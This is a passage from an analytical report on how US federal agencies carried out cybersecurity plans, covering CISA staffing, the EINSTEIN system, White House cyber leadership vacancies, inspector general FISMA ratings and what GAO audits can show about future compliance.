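However, agencies had 120 days to submit their plans, so the plans were due on 22 October 2026, after the usual September date for sending budget requests to OMB. Agencies that had kept their yearly cost estimates up to date could have included the money in their requests anyway. The others would have had to add it while OMB was reviewing their requests, or wait a year. The plans also had to follow NIST's transition guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST approved the final version on 21 October, one day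 before the plans were due, although agencies could work from an earlier draft.

Agencies had to email their plans to OMB, which did not promise to publish them, and no public count of how many met the October date seems to have appeared by early December. The president's budget, due in February 2027, should give the first public sign of whether OMB was willing to request the money agencies said they needed.

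### What stopped when CISA lost its staff?

An agency can also lose the staff for a task after accepting it. About 1,000 employees have left CISA during President Trump's second term, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The agency has kept most of its duties and gained new ones. Under the June memo, for example, it must help lead the encryption work for cloud services that several agencies share, and OMB encourages agencies to consult CISA about which of their systems are most vulnerable.

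Nobody seems to have publicly established which work stopped as a result. In September 2026 three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA review whether it still has the people, training and certifications it needs to hunt for intruders, respond to incidents, and support state governments and critical infrastructure, among other duties. The bill's lead sponsor, James Walkinshaw, said Congress needed "a clear accounting" of whether CISA had enough staff, skills and resources, which suggests that Congress does not have one.

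The sponsors are political opponents of the administration, but lawmakers in both parties have objected to the extent of the cuts, Starks reported. Republicans have nonetheless approved some of them. CISA was trying to hire hundreds of people, presumably because it believed it had lost people it needed, while the administration's latest budget proposal called for further reductions.

CISA was already late with the list of critical software and the proposed incident-reporting rule before the cuts, so its missed deadlines do not settle whether work lapses without money. The dispute with industry over the final rule would have slowed a fully staffed agency too.

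The logging guide due from CISA by 20 August 2026 would be a better test, since writing it depends much less on other people. The reviews and exercises that the Biden plan assigned to CISA would also be a better test if anyone published a list of the ones it completed. The cuts probably caused commitments to lapse, but this will remain unproven until an auditor compares what CISA delivered before and after the departures.

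### A programme that had the money

The Department of Homeland Security's intrusion-detection system was well funded but did not do well, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The system, officially the National Cybersecurity Protection System but better known as EINSTEIN, monitors traffic between civilian agencies' networks and the internet. The department had spent about $1.2 billion on it by the end of the 2014 fiscal year and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018.

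GAO audited EINSTEIN in January 2016 and concluded that it only partially met its objectives. The system looked for known patterns of malicious data, called signatures, and could not detect traffic that was merely unusual, so an attacker using a new method could get past it. It also missed many old methods. GAO checked 489 known vulnerabilities in five common programs and found that the system had signatures for 29 of them, or about 6 per cent.

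Agencies had not fully adopted it either. All 23 agencies required to use the detection service sent it at least some of their traffic, but only five were receiving the service that blocked attacks. The department depended on others for both services, since agencies had to route their traffic to the sensors and internet providers had to run the blocking. More money could not remove that dependence. Dependence on others also slowed the unfunded logging work.

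Some of the weaknesses came from design choices. Using signatures was defensible because they are a standard tool and stop repeated attacks well, but the department could have covered far more known vulnerabilities.

The money did pay for sensors that covered at least part of the traffic of every agency required to use them. No agency could have built these out of its spare funds. One programme can't show how often funded work disappoints, and GAO tends to audit programmes that Congress is already worried about. But this case shows that a budget does not guarantee a good result, even over several years and with a single department in charge.

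GAO also found that the department's performance measures did not gauge the quality, accuracy or effectiveness of the system's detection and blocking. The department could report its spending and the number of agencies connected, but not how many attacks the system was missing.

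## What happens when nobody is clearly in charge?

When auditors complain of unclear leadership, they may mean that nobody has been named to lead the work, that the lead lacks the power to make other agencies act, or that the position exists but is vacant.

The White House's top cyber job has been through all of these since 2009, so its history allows some comparisons. They are rough because the job has often been empty just after a new president arrived, when agencies would have been waiting for new policies anyway.

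### Seven months without a coordinator

President Obama's 2009 cyber review called for a White House official whose duties would include assigning agencies their roles in carrying out its other recommendations. Nobody held that job until December 2009, seven months after the review came out. Agency officials blamed the vacancy for their slow start, and GAO partly agreed, concluding that the job had stood empty for "a critical period of time".

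The vacancy plausibly explains part of the delay, because the review had made one person responsible for assigning the work, but it can't explain all of it. When GAO briefed congressional staff in August 2010, the coordinator had been in office for about seven months, as long as the job had been empty, and agencies still had no assigned roles for most of the recommendations. By then the obstacle was the White House's view that a committee was already doing the coordinating. Agency officials also had a reason to blame the vacancy, since that made the delay the White House's fault.

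### The White House abolishes the job

In May 2018 John Bolton, then the national security adviser, abolished the coordinator's post to reduce bureaucracy, according to The Hill's *Government watchdog recommends creation of White House cyber director position*. The decision had some basis, since the National Security Council already had a senior director for cybersecurity, and its staff told GAO that the coordinator's duties had passed to that official.

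All 191 activities in the 2019 plan had a lead agency, but GAO could not establish who would step in if a lead agency did nothing. Council staff said that agencies judged the status of their own activities. The staff spoke to each agency more or less often depending on the needs it described, even for the activities the plan ranked highest.

It is unclear whether any of this slowed the work. The White House published its 2018 strategy four months after it abolished the post, though drafting had probably begun earlier. For most of the years when the post existed, the country had no overarching cyber strategy. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the 191 activities agencies finished. GAO therefore argued from a general principle rather than from findings about this plan. Its view, which is sensible, is that the commitment of top leaders matters more than anything else when a government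 tries to improve how it works.

GAO recommended creating a White House leadership position by law, with authority over both policy and budgets, according to Defense One's *Watchdog calls for White House cyber director* (2020). Members of both parties were already pushing for a national cyber director, and GAO's recommendation added support to their effort.

### What Congress gave the new director

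Congress created ONCD on 1 January 2021, in that year's defence policy act. The act gave the new director much less authority over budgets than GAO's proposal might suggest. The table lists the main powers and limits in the act.

| Subject | What the director can do | What the director cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency budgets | Review yearly proposals and advise agency heads whether they fit the national strategy | Change or block a proposal |
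| Agencies' work | Monitor progress and recommend changes to organisation, staffing and spending | Give orders to an agency head |
| Major cyber attacks | Prepare response plans for the president's approval and check that agencies follow them | Direct investigations or military, diplomatic or intelligence operations |
| Staff | Hire staff, and borrow them from other agencies for up to three years | Use another agency's people or facilities without its consent |
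| Reporting | Report every year to the president and Congress on how far agencies have carried out the strategy | Not applicable |

The law also leaves every agency head's authority unchanged and allows the president to dismiss the director at any time. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the director had no significant legal authority apart from the president's. According to this analysis, the president does not have to nominate anyone to fill a vacancy and can take cyber advice from someone other than the director.

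DeBacker did identify one advantage the director has over the old coordinator. A president can legally delegate presidential powers to a Senate-confirmed official, but not to an ordinary White House aide. A director with such a delegation could, for instance, approve the government's plans for responding to cyber attacks without sending them to the president. A president who wants a strong director could therefore give the post more power.

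Congress gained less oversight than it might have expected. DeBacker thought the executive branch would treat the director like other presidential advisers and ask Congress to seek information from the agencies first. ONCD is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. In practice, ONCD answered many of GAO's questions about the 2023 plan.

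The new office started slowly. The Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, in June 2021. Congress provided $21 million in November 2021, ten months after creating the office, and by August 2022 the office had about 55 employees, according to GAO's *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*. The national strategy followed in March 2023. Inglis made up for part of the missing budget power by appointing a deputy who was also the federal chief information security officer at OMB.

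CSC 2.0 (2026) judged that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy but could not enforce decisions or align agencies' cyber spending. The group continues the work of the commission that urged Congress to create the national cyber director post. It wants Congress to strengthen the office, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses, but its description matches the law.

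### The vacancy of 2023

Inglis resigned early in 2023, and his deputy, Kemba Walden, became acting director. MeriTalk reported that GAO warned the vacancy left "a key leadership role" unfilled and posed a challenge to carrying out the new strategy. A U.S. Senate committee considered Harry Coker's nomination that autumn, but he did not take over until December.

The work does not seem to have slowed. The White House published the implementation plan while Walden was in charge, and by ONCD's own count agencies finished nearly all the initiatives due by September 2023. Many of those initiatives were easy, but this is still the best test in the record of how a vacancy affects the work, because the president and his policies stayed the same.

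The 2009 vacancy did more harm, likely for two reasons. In 2009 agencies were waiting for someone to tell them what to do, but in 2023 they had a plan with a responsible agency and a date for each initiative. The office in 2023 also still had dozens of staff and a deputy who knew the work, whereas the coordinator's job in 2009 was new.

### Who leads the work on quantum threats?

In November 2024 GAO reported that no single body was responsible for coordinating the government's emerging strategy for protecting encryption from future quantum computers. Several federal bodies, including ONCD, had issued the documents that made up the strategy. GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director take the lead and make sure the documents covered all six desirable characteristics.

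ONCD neither agreed nor disagreed. In August 2025 its staff told GAO that they were open to the idea but that the decision depended on the new director, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to Sean Cairncross soon after he took office. The office had been without a confirmed director since the change of president in January. Staff could continue existing work and were still developing outcome measures for the Biden plan, but they would not commit the office to a new role without a director.

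Putting the director in charge may not have required a new decision. Since 2021 the law had made the director responsible for coordinating how agencies carry out national cyber policy, and for advising the president on new technology that could weaken the country's cybersecurity, which describes quantum computers well. But when Congress assigns a duty in general terms, officials can still be unsure whether it covers a particular problem.

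The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* listed lighter requirements for adopting post-quantum cryptography among the 2025 changes, but the March 2026 strategy called for agencies to adopt it faster. In June 2026, 19 months after GAO's recommendation, President Trump's order on post-quantum cryptography put OMB and the National Cyber Director jointly in charge.

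The order filled the gap GAO had found, although it named two leads rather than one. Agencies at least know to follow OMB's dates.

The lack of a lead probably did little to slow the agencies themselves. OMB had already told them to list their vulnerable encryption, and GAO attributed the gaps in those lists partly to missing expertise and processes. OMB's guidance on migration plans was late even though a law had given that task to OMB alone.

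### The changes of November 2026

News that Cairncross was leaving broke on 19 November 2026, and accounts of the reason differ. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years, that the parting was amicable, and that he was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, the president's chief of staff, had pushed him out because he lacked cyber credentials (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). A source told Fox Business that he had been fired. Geller wrote that he had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security.

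These accounts are partly compatible. A director who had fallen out with colleagues might well decline to stay, and the White House might be glad to see him go. No public evidence settles the matter.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director the same day. The White House announced the choice in *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Four days later the president decided to nominate her for the permanent job, and an official said the reason was the "overwhelming" support she had received (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). She had to give up the acting role because the same person cannot be both acting director and the nominee (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). Jay Clayton, the director of national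 intelligence, took over as acting director, and Davies became a senior adviser in the office.

ONCD thus had three heads in five days. Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies and coordinates the government's AI policy, so he has less time for the office than Walden had in 2023. A White House official said Clayton had worked closely with ONCD through his AI role (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). The office also lost experience when Cairncross's head of policy left in June.

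It is too early to see any effect on the work, but if the vacancy delays anything, it will most likely be the action plan for the March 2026 strategy. ONCD was drafting the plan, no other office has a clear duty to finish it, and a new director may want to change it. The move to quantum-safe encryption is less exposed because OMB also leads it and agencies already have their deadlines.

### Which kind of unclear leadership causes delay?

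The evidence for delay is strongest where agencies did not know their roles. In 2010, the agencies themselves gave this as the reason for the delays, and GAO agreed. The White House later assigned most of the roles, and most of the unfinished items were eventually closed. This fits the agencies' explanation but does not prove it, because the items also had more time.

A vacant post caused delays when others needed a decision that only its holder could make. That happened in 2009, when nobody could assign roles, and on a smaller scale in 2025, when ONCD would not say whether it would lead on quantum threats. Both vacancies followed a change of president. In 2023, when most decisions had been made before the plan came out, GAO reasonably warned that the vacancy could slow the work, but no slowdown appeared.

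Lack of authority is the hardest of the three to link to delay. ONCD could not give orders, yet agencies completed nearly all the initiatives due by March 2024 under its plan. CISA could not enforce its cloud security directive, and most agencies missed the deadline. This is weak evidence that stronger powers would have helped, because most agencies also missed the logging target in OMB's binding guidance. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but in the logging case formal authority was not enough to overcome agencies' lack of staff or technical means.

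Authority may still matter when agencies can act but would rather not. ONCD staff could take disputes to deputy secretaries, but that only helps if a deputy secretary sides with them. The audits contain no clear case of an agency refusing an ONCD request, perhaps because such disputes happen in private.

### What a law protects

In 2021, Congress mainly secured ONCD's existence. Bolton was able to abolish the coordinator's post as an internal White House matter, but abolishing ONCD would take an act of Congress, and the office has survived a change of president and a sudden change of director. Even a weak office is useful if it lasts, because auditors can question it. In August 2025 they could ask ONCD what had become of the Biden plan's outcome measures and get an answer, whereas it is unclear what became of the 191 activities from 2019.

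The law protects the office's duties as well, but less firmly. Any director must review budgets, monitor agencies and report to Congress every year. But the law doesn't require the report to be public, and a director could put great effort into these duties or almost none. ONCD never published the promised 2026 update to the Biden plan, and no law required it to.

The law lets the president remove the national cyber director at any time, leave the job empty, or rely on another adviser. Senate confirmation gives the post more standing but makes it slower to fill. ONCD had no confirmed director for most of 2023 and for more than six months of 2025, and it has none now. If the Senate has not confirmed Davies by January, she will need Democratic votes. CISA has a similar problem because several senators have placed holds on the president's nominee to lead it.

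A law also cannot give a director influence. DeBacker wrote in 2021 that a director's influence would depend on politics and on the director's relationship with the president. Cairncross had the same legal powers on the day he left as on the day he was confirmed.

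## Did carrying out the plans make government systems safer?

Agencies finished most of the documents that White House plans asked for but fell behind on changes to their own computers. Neither fact shows whether those computers became harder to break into. The closest evidence is the annual security reviews by agencies' inspectors general. They rated about two thirds of the largest agencies as still falling short in 2023, a small improvement on 2017.

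### What the yearly reviews measure

Under the information security law of 2002, inspectors general mainly reported whether their agency complied with the rules. FISMA, which replaced that law in 2014, also required them to judge whether the agency's security was effective. By 2017 they had replaced their old, mostly yes-or-no questions with a five-level scale in every area, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) from CIGIE, their joint council.

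The fiscal year 2025 reviews covered ten areas: governance, supply chains, risk and equipment, secure computer set-up, control over who can log in, data protection, staff training, continuous monitoring, incident response, and recovery plans.

| Level | Name | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they arise |
| 2 | Defined | Has written policies but does not apply them consistently |
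| 3 | Consistently implemented | Applies its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | Collects such measures and uses them to make changes |
| 5 | Optimised | Follows its policies as routine and updates them as threats and needs change |

OMB counts level 4 and above as effective. For each question scored below level 4, the inspector general must explain the score, according to CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025).

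Level 4 is mostly a test of how an agency manages security. An agency at level 3 may fail because it does not measure its results, even if it protects its systems fairly well. Attackers may still break into an agency at level 4, although it knows a good deal about its own security.

Inspectors general can also depart from the level 4 rule if their agency's circumstances justify it. In 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Education both scored level 3 on all five broad functions reviewers then used, but the EPA's inspector general called its programme effective and Education's called its programme ineffective. The scores are in GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024).

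In 2023, reviewers also changed how they calculate each area's score. They used to give each area its most common score, so an area with four answers at level 4 and three at level 2 counted as level 4. They now average the answers, which gives the same area 3.1.

In 2022, GAO asked OMB for a more precise overall rating than "effective" or "not effective". OMB disagreed, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility. As of August 2026, OMB still had no plans to act, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022).

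### How many large agencies pass?

GAO's counts cover the 23 largest civilian agencies, because the Defense Department's results are classified.

| Fiscal year | Agencies with an effective programme | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 5 to 7 of 23 each year | 22 to 30% |
| 2020 | 7 of 23 | 30% |
| 2021 | 5 of 23 | 22% |
| 2022 | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| 2023 | About 8 | About a third |

The last row is an estimate based on CIGIE's report that the figure for large agencies, this time including Defense, was about 4 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2020. That increase probably represents one more agency.

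The jump in 2022 may be partly due to a change in the test, since reviewers cut it from 57 questions to 20 that year. Large agencies did better on the shorter list, while smaller agencies did worse. The share of all agencies that passed stayed at about 60 per cent from 2020 to 2023. CIGIE suspected that large departments do worse because they have many bureaus, each with its own systems.

For 2025, the results of seven of the 23 can be compared with their results in 2022. (In the names of these reports, OIG means Office of Inspector General.) Four of the seven passed in both years:

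- The audit firm Williams Adley (2025) found the Department of Education's programme effective.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, reported an effective rating.
- The US Agency for International Development passed for the part of the year that its reviewers covered, according to USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025*.
- The EPA passed at level 4, according to EPA OIG (2026). It had risen a level since 2022, but the pass-or-fail label hid the improvement.

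The other three fell short in both years. The health department failed for the sixth year running, according to HHS OIG, and OPM OIG (2025) rated the government's personnel office at level 2. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration was below level 4 in nine of the ten areas.

The Small Business Administration was one of only three agencies to meet the 2023 deadline for event logging. This may have helped it score level 5 on incident response, the area that logging supports most directly. But it scored level 2 in six other areas, and SBA OIG (2026) found that it had slipped in three of them.

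GAO's *National Strategy, Roles, and Responsibilities Need to Be Better Defined* (2013) reports that 8 of 22 major agencies complied with the law's risk management requirements, down from 13 of 24 the year before. These figures aren't comparable with the later ones, because they cover one area rather than a whole programme and measure compliance rather than effectiveness. The fall looks real, though, because even if the two missing agencies had both complied, the total would have been 10 of 24.

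GAO also asked the inspectors general of 24 agencies what made security programmes ineffective. Twenty-one cited weak accountability among managers, 19 a lack of resources, and 12 unclear roles. But only four called the lack of resources a significant factor, and only three said the same of unclear roles.

### A service that met the law and lost its users

In 2015 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies and agencies to share data about cyber threats. The department launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. An indicator is data that helps identify an attack, such as an internet address used by hackers. When one participant's computers send in an address, the service passes it to the others, which can block it before the hackers reach them. Joining is free and voluntary.

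DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly figures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million of them, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because a single company joined and supplied more than 80 per cent of the data, but the number of participants barely recovered.

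The inspector general blamed CISA, which runs the service, for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. DHS OIG (2022) had earlier recommended that CISA hire the staff it needed and finish upgrading the system.

Yet in both reports the inspector general found that CISA had met the law's requirements. CISA had written the policies, classified the data properly and kept track of security clearances. Congress had required a process for sharing but made participation voluntary, so CISA could comply while two thirds of the participants left.

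The service may still have been useful to those who stayed. The participants who replied to the inspector general called it an effective tool, but they were only 10 of the 135 he approached, and none was a federal agency. According to an article on Mondaq, inspectors general from seven parts of the government judged sharing under the 2015 law adequate, though barriers remained. Their review covered all sharing under the law, so it does not contradict the findings about this one service.

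The service costs about $1 million a month, and CISA promised to weigh its costs and benefits by June 2026. The number of indicators would be a poor measure of the benefits, because one new indicator is more useful than ten million that everyone has already blocked.

### Did the Pentagon close tasks too early?

The Defense Department published a cyber strategy in April 2015 with 49 tasks. GAO examined the 22 that dealt with protecting the department's own networks and its suppliers (*DOD's Monitoring of Progress in Implementing Cyber Strategies Can Be Strengthened*, 2017). It found that the department had taken some action on all 22 but had marked some as complete before they were finished.

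This happened because, under the department's rule, the office that tracked the strategy closed a task once the responsible part of the department had started work and built the remaining steps into its normal procedures.

The office closed a task to assess the cybersecurity of existing and future weapons after officials sent Congress a plan and set up a process for future weapons. In May 2017 officials told GAO that they had not finished the first 136 assessments, which were due by the end of 2019. The office also closed a task on keeping the department running during a cyber attack after the department issued interim guidance and told its components to update their emergency plans by December 2017.

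The rule was partly reasonable, since a small office can't track every task for years and routine management has to take over at some point. The weapons assessments were also on schedule. But the office followed up on closed tasks only case by case, and by April 2017 it had not reopened any. A senior official using the tracker could not tell whether a closed task was finished or had only begun.

The department also had a monthly scorecard that measured security directly and should have revealed such problems, but it acknowledged that the data behind all 11 measures were unreliable. Each component was supposed to submit a plan for automating its data by November 2015, but none had done so by April 2017.

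GAO did not publish how many tasks the office closed early or test whether the finished ones had made networks safer. Its audit is good evidence that a task marked "complete" may only have been started, but it can't show how common this was.

### Why the number of break-ins doesn't settle the question

The obvious test of a security plan is whether break-ins fall, but the incident totals that federal agencies report to CISA are hard to interpret. Reported incidents rose by 782 per cent between 2006 and 2012, and fell from 35,277 in 2017 to 30,659 in 2022. In 2023 there were 32,211. ExecutiveGov reported this as a rise of 9.9 per cent, but it is only 5 per cent above GAO's figure for 2022, so officials must have counted 2022 in two different ways.

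Better detection also raises the number of reported incidents. OMB reported that agencies got better at detecting attacks in 2023, which may explain some of that year's rise. Agencies can't report intrusions they don't notice, and many don't have a full list of what they need to monitor. In September 2026, only 7 of 22 agencies had met all of OMB's requirements for listing networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment, according to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026).

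Serious incidents are harder to miss, but they are rare. Civilian agencies had three major ones in 2022, at Agriculture, Education and the Treasury. Of the three, only Education had a programme rated effective that year, and its breach came through a loan website run by a contractor. One in three is about the share we would expect if the ratings had no bearing on major incidents, but three cases are far too few to show that they had none.

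The government finished rolling out the email filter in EINSTEIN, its intrusion-detection system, but by then the filter was no longer needed. When GAO criticised EINSTEIN in 2016, only five large agencies were using its blocking service. By 2022 all 23 large agencies had its email filter. In December 2023 CISA switched the filter off because most agencies had bought commercial filters that were at least as good.

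Attackers' tools may now be improving faster. In December 2026 bank regulators had to defend their security to Congress after a breach of a Treasury system, as attacks using AI increased (FedScoop, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026). GAO is examining a summer 2026 hack of a Homeland Security information network (DiMolfetta, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*, 2026). Homeland Security's programme was rated effective in 2022. The breach four years later does not show that the rating was wrong, because the department's defences may have worsened since then or it may have faced a better attacker.

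### Would security have been worse without the plans?

Supporters of the plans can reply that the fair comparison is with a government that never wrote them. Information chiefs and security chiefs at all 24 large agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their programmes, to a great extent at 14 agencies and to a moderate extent at 10. Because these officials run the programmes, they have reason to rate them favourably, but they also know them best.

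The administration's own numbers were favourable too. OMB scores agencies out of 100 on mostly self-reported measures. Twelve agencies scored above 90 in 2023, up from one in 2022, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). But OMB described 2023 as a year of dramatic change in how it chose the measures and collected the data, so an agency's score could have risen without any change in its security.

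The supporters' best argument is that the inspectors general's test became harder. Reviewers added supply chains as a new area in 2021 and began counting it towards their ratings in 2022. If the standard rises every few years, agencies can make progress while the pass rate stays the same. This fits CIGIE's averages, which improved on 18 of 20 core questions between 2021 and 2023.

I find this reply plausible, but nobody has tested it properly.

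 Several kinds of evidence could do so.

Simulated attacks are one way to measure whether systems have become safer. An agency authorises a group, called a red team, to attack its systems as a real adversary would. If red teams used the same methods on the same kinds of system every year, changes in the attackers would not distort the results. They would also need to try current methods, to see whether defences were keeping up. In 2022 only 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies had a red team, and 318 of their 6,218 systems, or 5 per cent, went through such an exercise.

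Auditors could also compare agencies that received the same defence at different times. By the end of September 2023, CISA had finished installing software that monitors individual devices at 36 of the 54 agencies it was helping. If intruders went unnoticed for longer at the other 18, that would be evidence that the software worked. The first 36 agencies may have been better organised, so auditors would also have to compare each agency with its own earlier record.

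The time an agency takes to deal with an incident is another useful measure, because it depends less on how many attackers try. In 2022 the average was 20 days, but two agencies took 131 and 168 days. If an agency's time fell after it carried out a plan, and did not fall at agencies that had not carried out theirs, that would be evidence that the plan helped.

In January 2024, GAO recommended that OMB tie its security measures more clearly to performance goals and take better account of risk. A year later OMB replied that it was acting on the recommendation but gave no details, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

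## How far can audits support a forecast?

Auditors often find that a lapsed task had no date, no budget or no clear lead. But audits rarely contain the information a forecaster would need to predict, from the lack of a date, that a new commitment will lapse.

### From a missing feature to a lapse

Suppose a government makes 200 promises and sets dates for half of them. Agencies keep 80 of the 100 dated promises and 70 of the 100 undated ones. An auditor who studies only the 50 broken promises will find that 30 of them, or 60 per cent, had no date, and may reasonably name missing dates as a leading cause. But someone who predicts that the next undated promise will lapse has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong. Dates help in this example, but agencies keep most promises even without them.

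An auditor would have to follow kept promises as well as broken ones to learn the figures of 70 and 80. The 2019 cyber plan listed 145 activities with dates and 46 without, so an auditor could have done this if the White House had released the results.

Some features hardly vary across strategies. None of the seven strategies that GAO graded in 2004 had a cost estimate, and neither the 2018 nor the 2023 cyber strategy had a full set of costs. If every strategy lacks a cost estimate, its absence can't explain why agencies carried out one strategy better than another.

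Other features tend to appear together. The 2023 cyber plan had dates, a responsible agency for every initiative, monthly meetings and a public list, and many of its early initiatives only required a document. Agencies finished nearly all of the early initiatives, but nobody can say how much each feature contributed. Officials who set dates probably also choose feasible tasks and follow up with the people responsible, so a date may mainly be a sign that somebody cares about the work.

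### Who chooses what GAO audits?

In the 2025 fiscal year, GAO spent 96 per cent of its resources for audits and similar work on subjects that Congress had requested or mandated, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. Committees presumably ask more often about programmes that worry them, so the failure rate among audited programmes is probably higher than the rate across government.

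Selection for audit can also hide a real link between planning and results. Suppose Congress sends GAO a programme either because its plan is poor or because it is visibly failing. A well-planned programme will then reach GAO mostly when it fails, so most of the well-planned programmes in GAO's files will be failures. Comparing good and poor plans within those files will therefore understate how much planning matters. Selection may hide the effect of funding in the same way. EINSTEIN, the intrusion-detection system that missed most known vulnerabilities, was well funded but may have reached GAO because it was failing.

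The first makes failure look too common and the second makes the causes of failure harder to see, so the two effects don't cancel out neatly.

Audits also describe the past. GAO's findings on quantum-safe encryption were more than a year old when they became public, and its main follow-up figure lags further. The rate it published in November 2026 covers recommendations it made five years earlier, before the 2023 cyber strategy.

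### How many recommendations do agencies carry out?

GAO's *Performance* reports that newest rate as 78 per cent, just short of GAO's target of 80. It was 77 per cent in 2025 and 70 per cent in 2024. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is hard to interpret because in 2025 GAO began giving agencies five years to act instead of four.

For cybersecurity the answer depends heavily on which recommendations one counts.

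| Recommendations | Share implemented | As of |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, made five years earlier | 78% | Fiscal year 2026 |
| All cybersecurity since 2010 | About 83% (3,300 of 4,000) | April 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, public reports only | 65% (1,043 of 1,610) | May 2024 |
| – Securing federal systems | 74% (618 of 839) | May 2024 |
| – National strategy and oversight | 57% (226 of 396) | May 2024 |
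| – Privacy and sensitive data | 55% (137 of 249) | May 2024 |
| – Critical infrastructure | 49% (62 of 126) | May 2024 |

The 83 per cent comes from GAO (2026), which reported that agencies had "acted on" about 3,300 recommendations. The figures for public reports come from GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024).

Two years of progress cannot fully explain the gap between 83 and 65 per cent. Most of the roughly 2,400 recommendations outside the public count must be in reports that GAO restricts for security reasons. If so, agencies have acted on more than 90 per cent of those, which probably include many narrow technical fixes. For example, one review of the State Department's cybersecurity produced hundreds of recommendations.

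A forecaster interested in national strategies should therefore start from the 57 per cent rather than the 83 per cent. Even that figure changes quickly. In December 2022 agencies had implemented only 145 of 335 public recommendations on strategy, or 43 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO's Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies*. Seventeen months later they had implemented 81 more, so many of the recommendations that looked neglected in 2022 were only delayed.

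The differences between the four areas offer a rough test of the idea that work lags when it depends on other people. Consistent with that idea, agencies did best on their own systems and worst on critical infrastructure, which mostly belongs to companies and local governments. They also did better on their systems than on strategy and oversight, so the pattern isn't simply that documents are easy and computers are hard. One agency can probably carry out much of the advice on systems by fixing one thing, whereas advice on strategy often requires the White House to settle something for everybody. The test is rough because the four groups may differ in age as well as subject.

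All these rates depend on GAO's decisions to close recommendations, and it sometimes closes them generously. It did so with its 2010 advice on assigning roles, though not with the companion advice on milestones. The Defense Department's habit of closing tasks it had only begun is a bigger problem than any found in GAO's closures.

The rates also give a minor fix the same weight as a major reform. The Department of Homeland Security has implemented 86 per cent of GAO's recommendations, but ExecutiveGov reported much slower progress on the ones GAO considers most important. There were 39 of these in May 2025. By the following summer the department had implemented five, and GAO had dropped two as no longer valid and added seven, leaving the total at 39.

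### Do audits make agencies act?

Agencies may carry out a task because an auditor will check it. If this is common, a forecast based on audits will overestimate how often agencies carry out commitments that nobody checks.

Some direct evidence suggests that audits can prompt agencies to act. GAO often shares its recommendations while an audit is under way, and State Department officials immediately began acting on many of those they received. They might have made some of these fixes later without GAO, but the timing suggests that the audit prompted them to start.

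An experiment in Indonesia provides a cleaner test in a very different setting. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied about 600 villages that were building roads with public money. He arranged for some villages to learn beforehand that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending that was missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. Because Olken assigned the audits at random, the difference can't be due to auditors choosing better or worse villages.

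The experiment concerned theft, which a village can decide to stop, but an agency that lacks engineers can't install new software just because GAO is watching. The 19 recommendations on event logging stayed open for more than two years despite repeated follow-up. Audits probably speed up work that an agency can do but has been putting off, and do much less where it lacks the means.

### What has happened to the auditors since January 2025?

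President Trump began dismissing inspectors general in his first week back in office. The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither in January 2025. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She did not reinstate the officials, reasoning that the president could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

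The ruling shows how little the notice rule protects an auditor whom the president wants to remove. A stronger rule now looks less likely to survive in court, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The June case did not concern inspectors general, but Congress would have trouble arguing that they deserve more protection than the agency heads who lost it.

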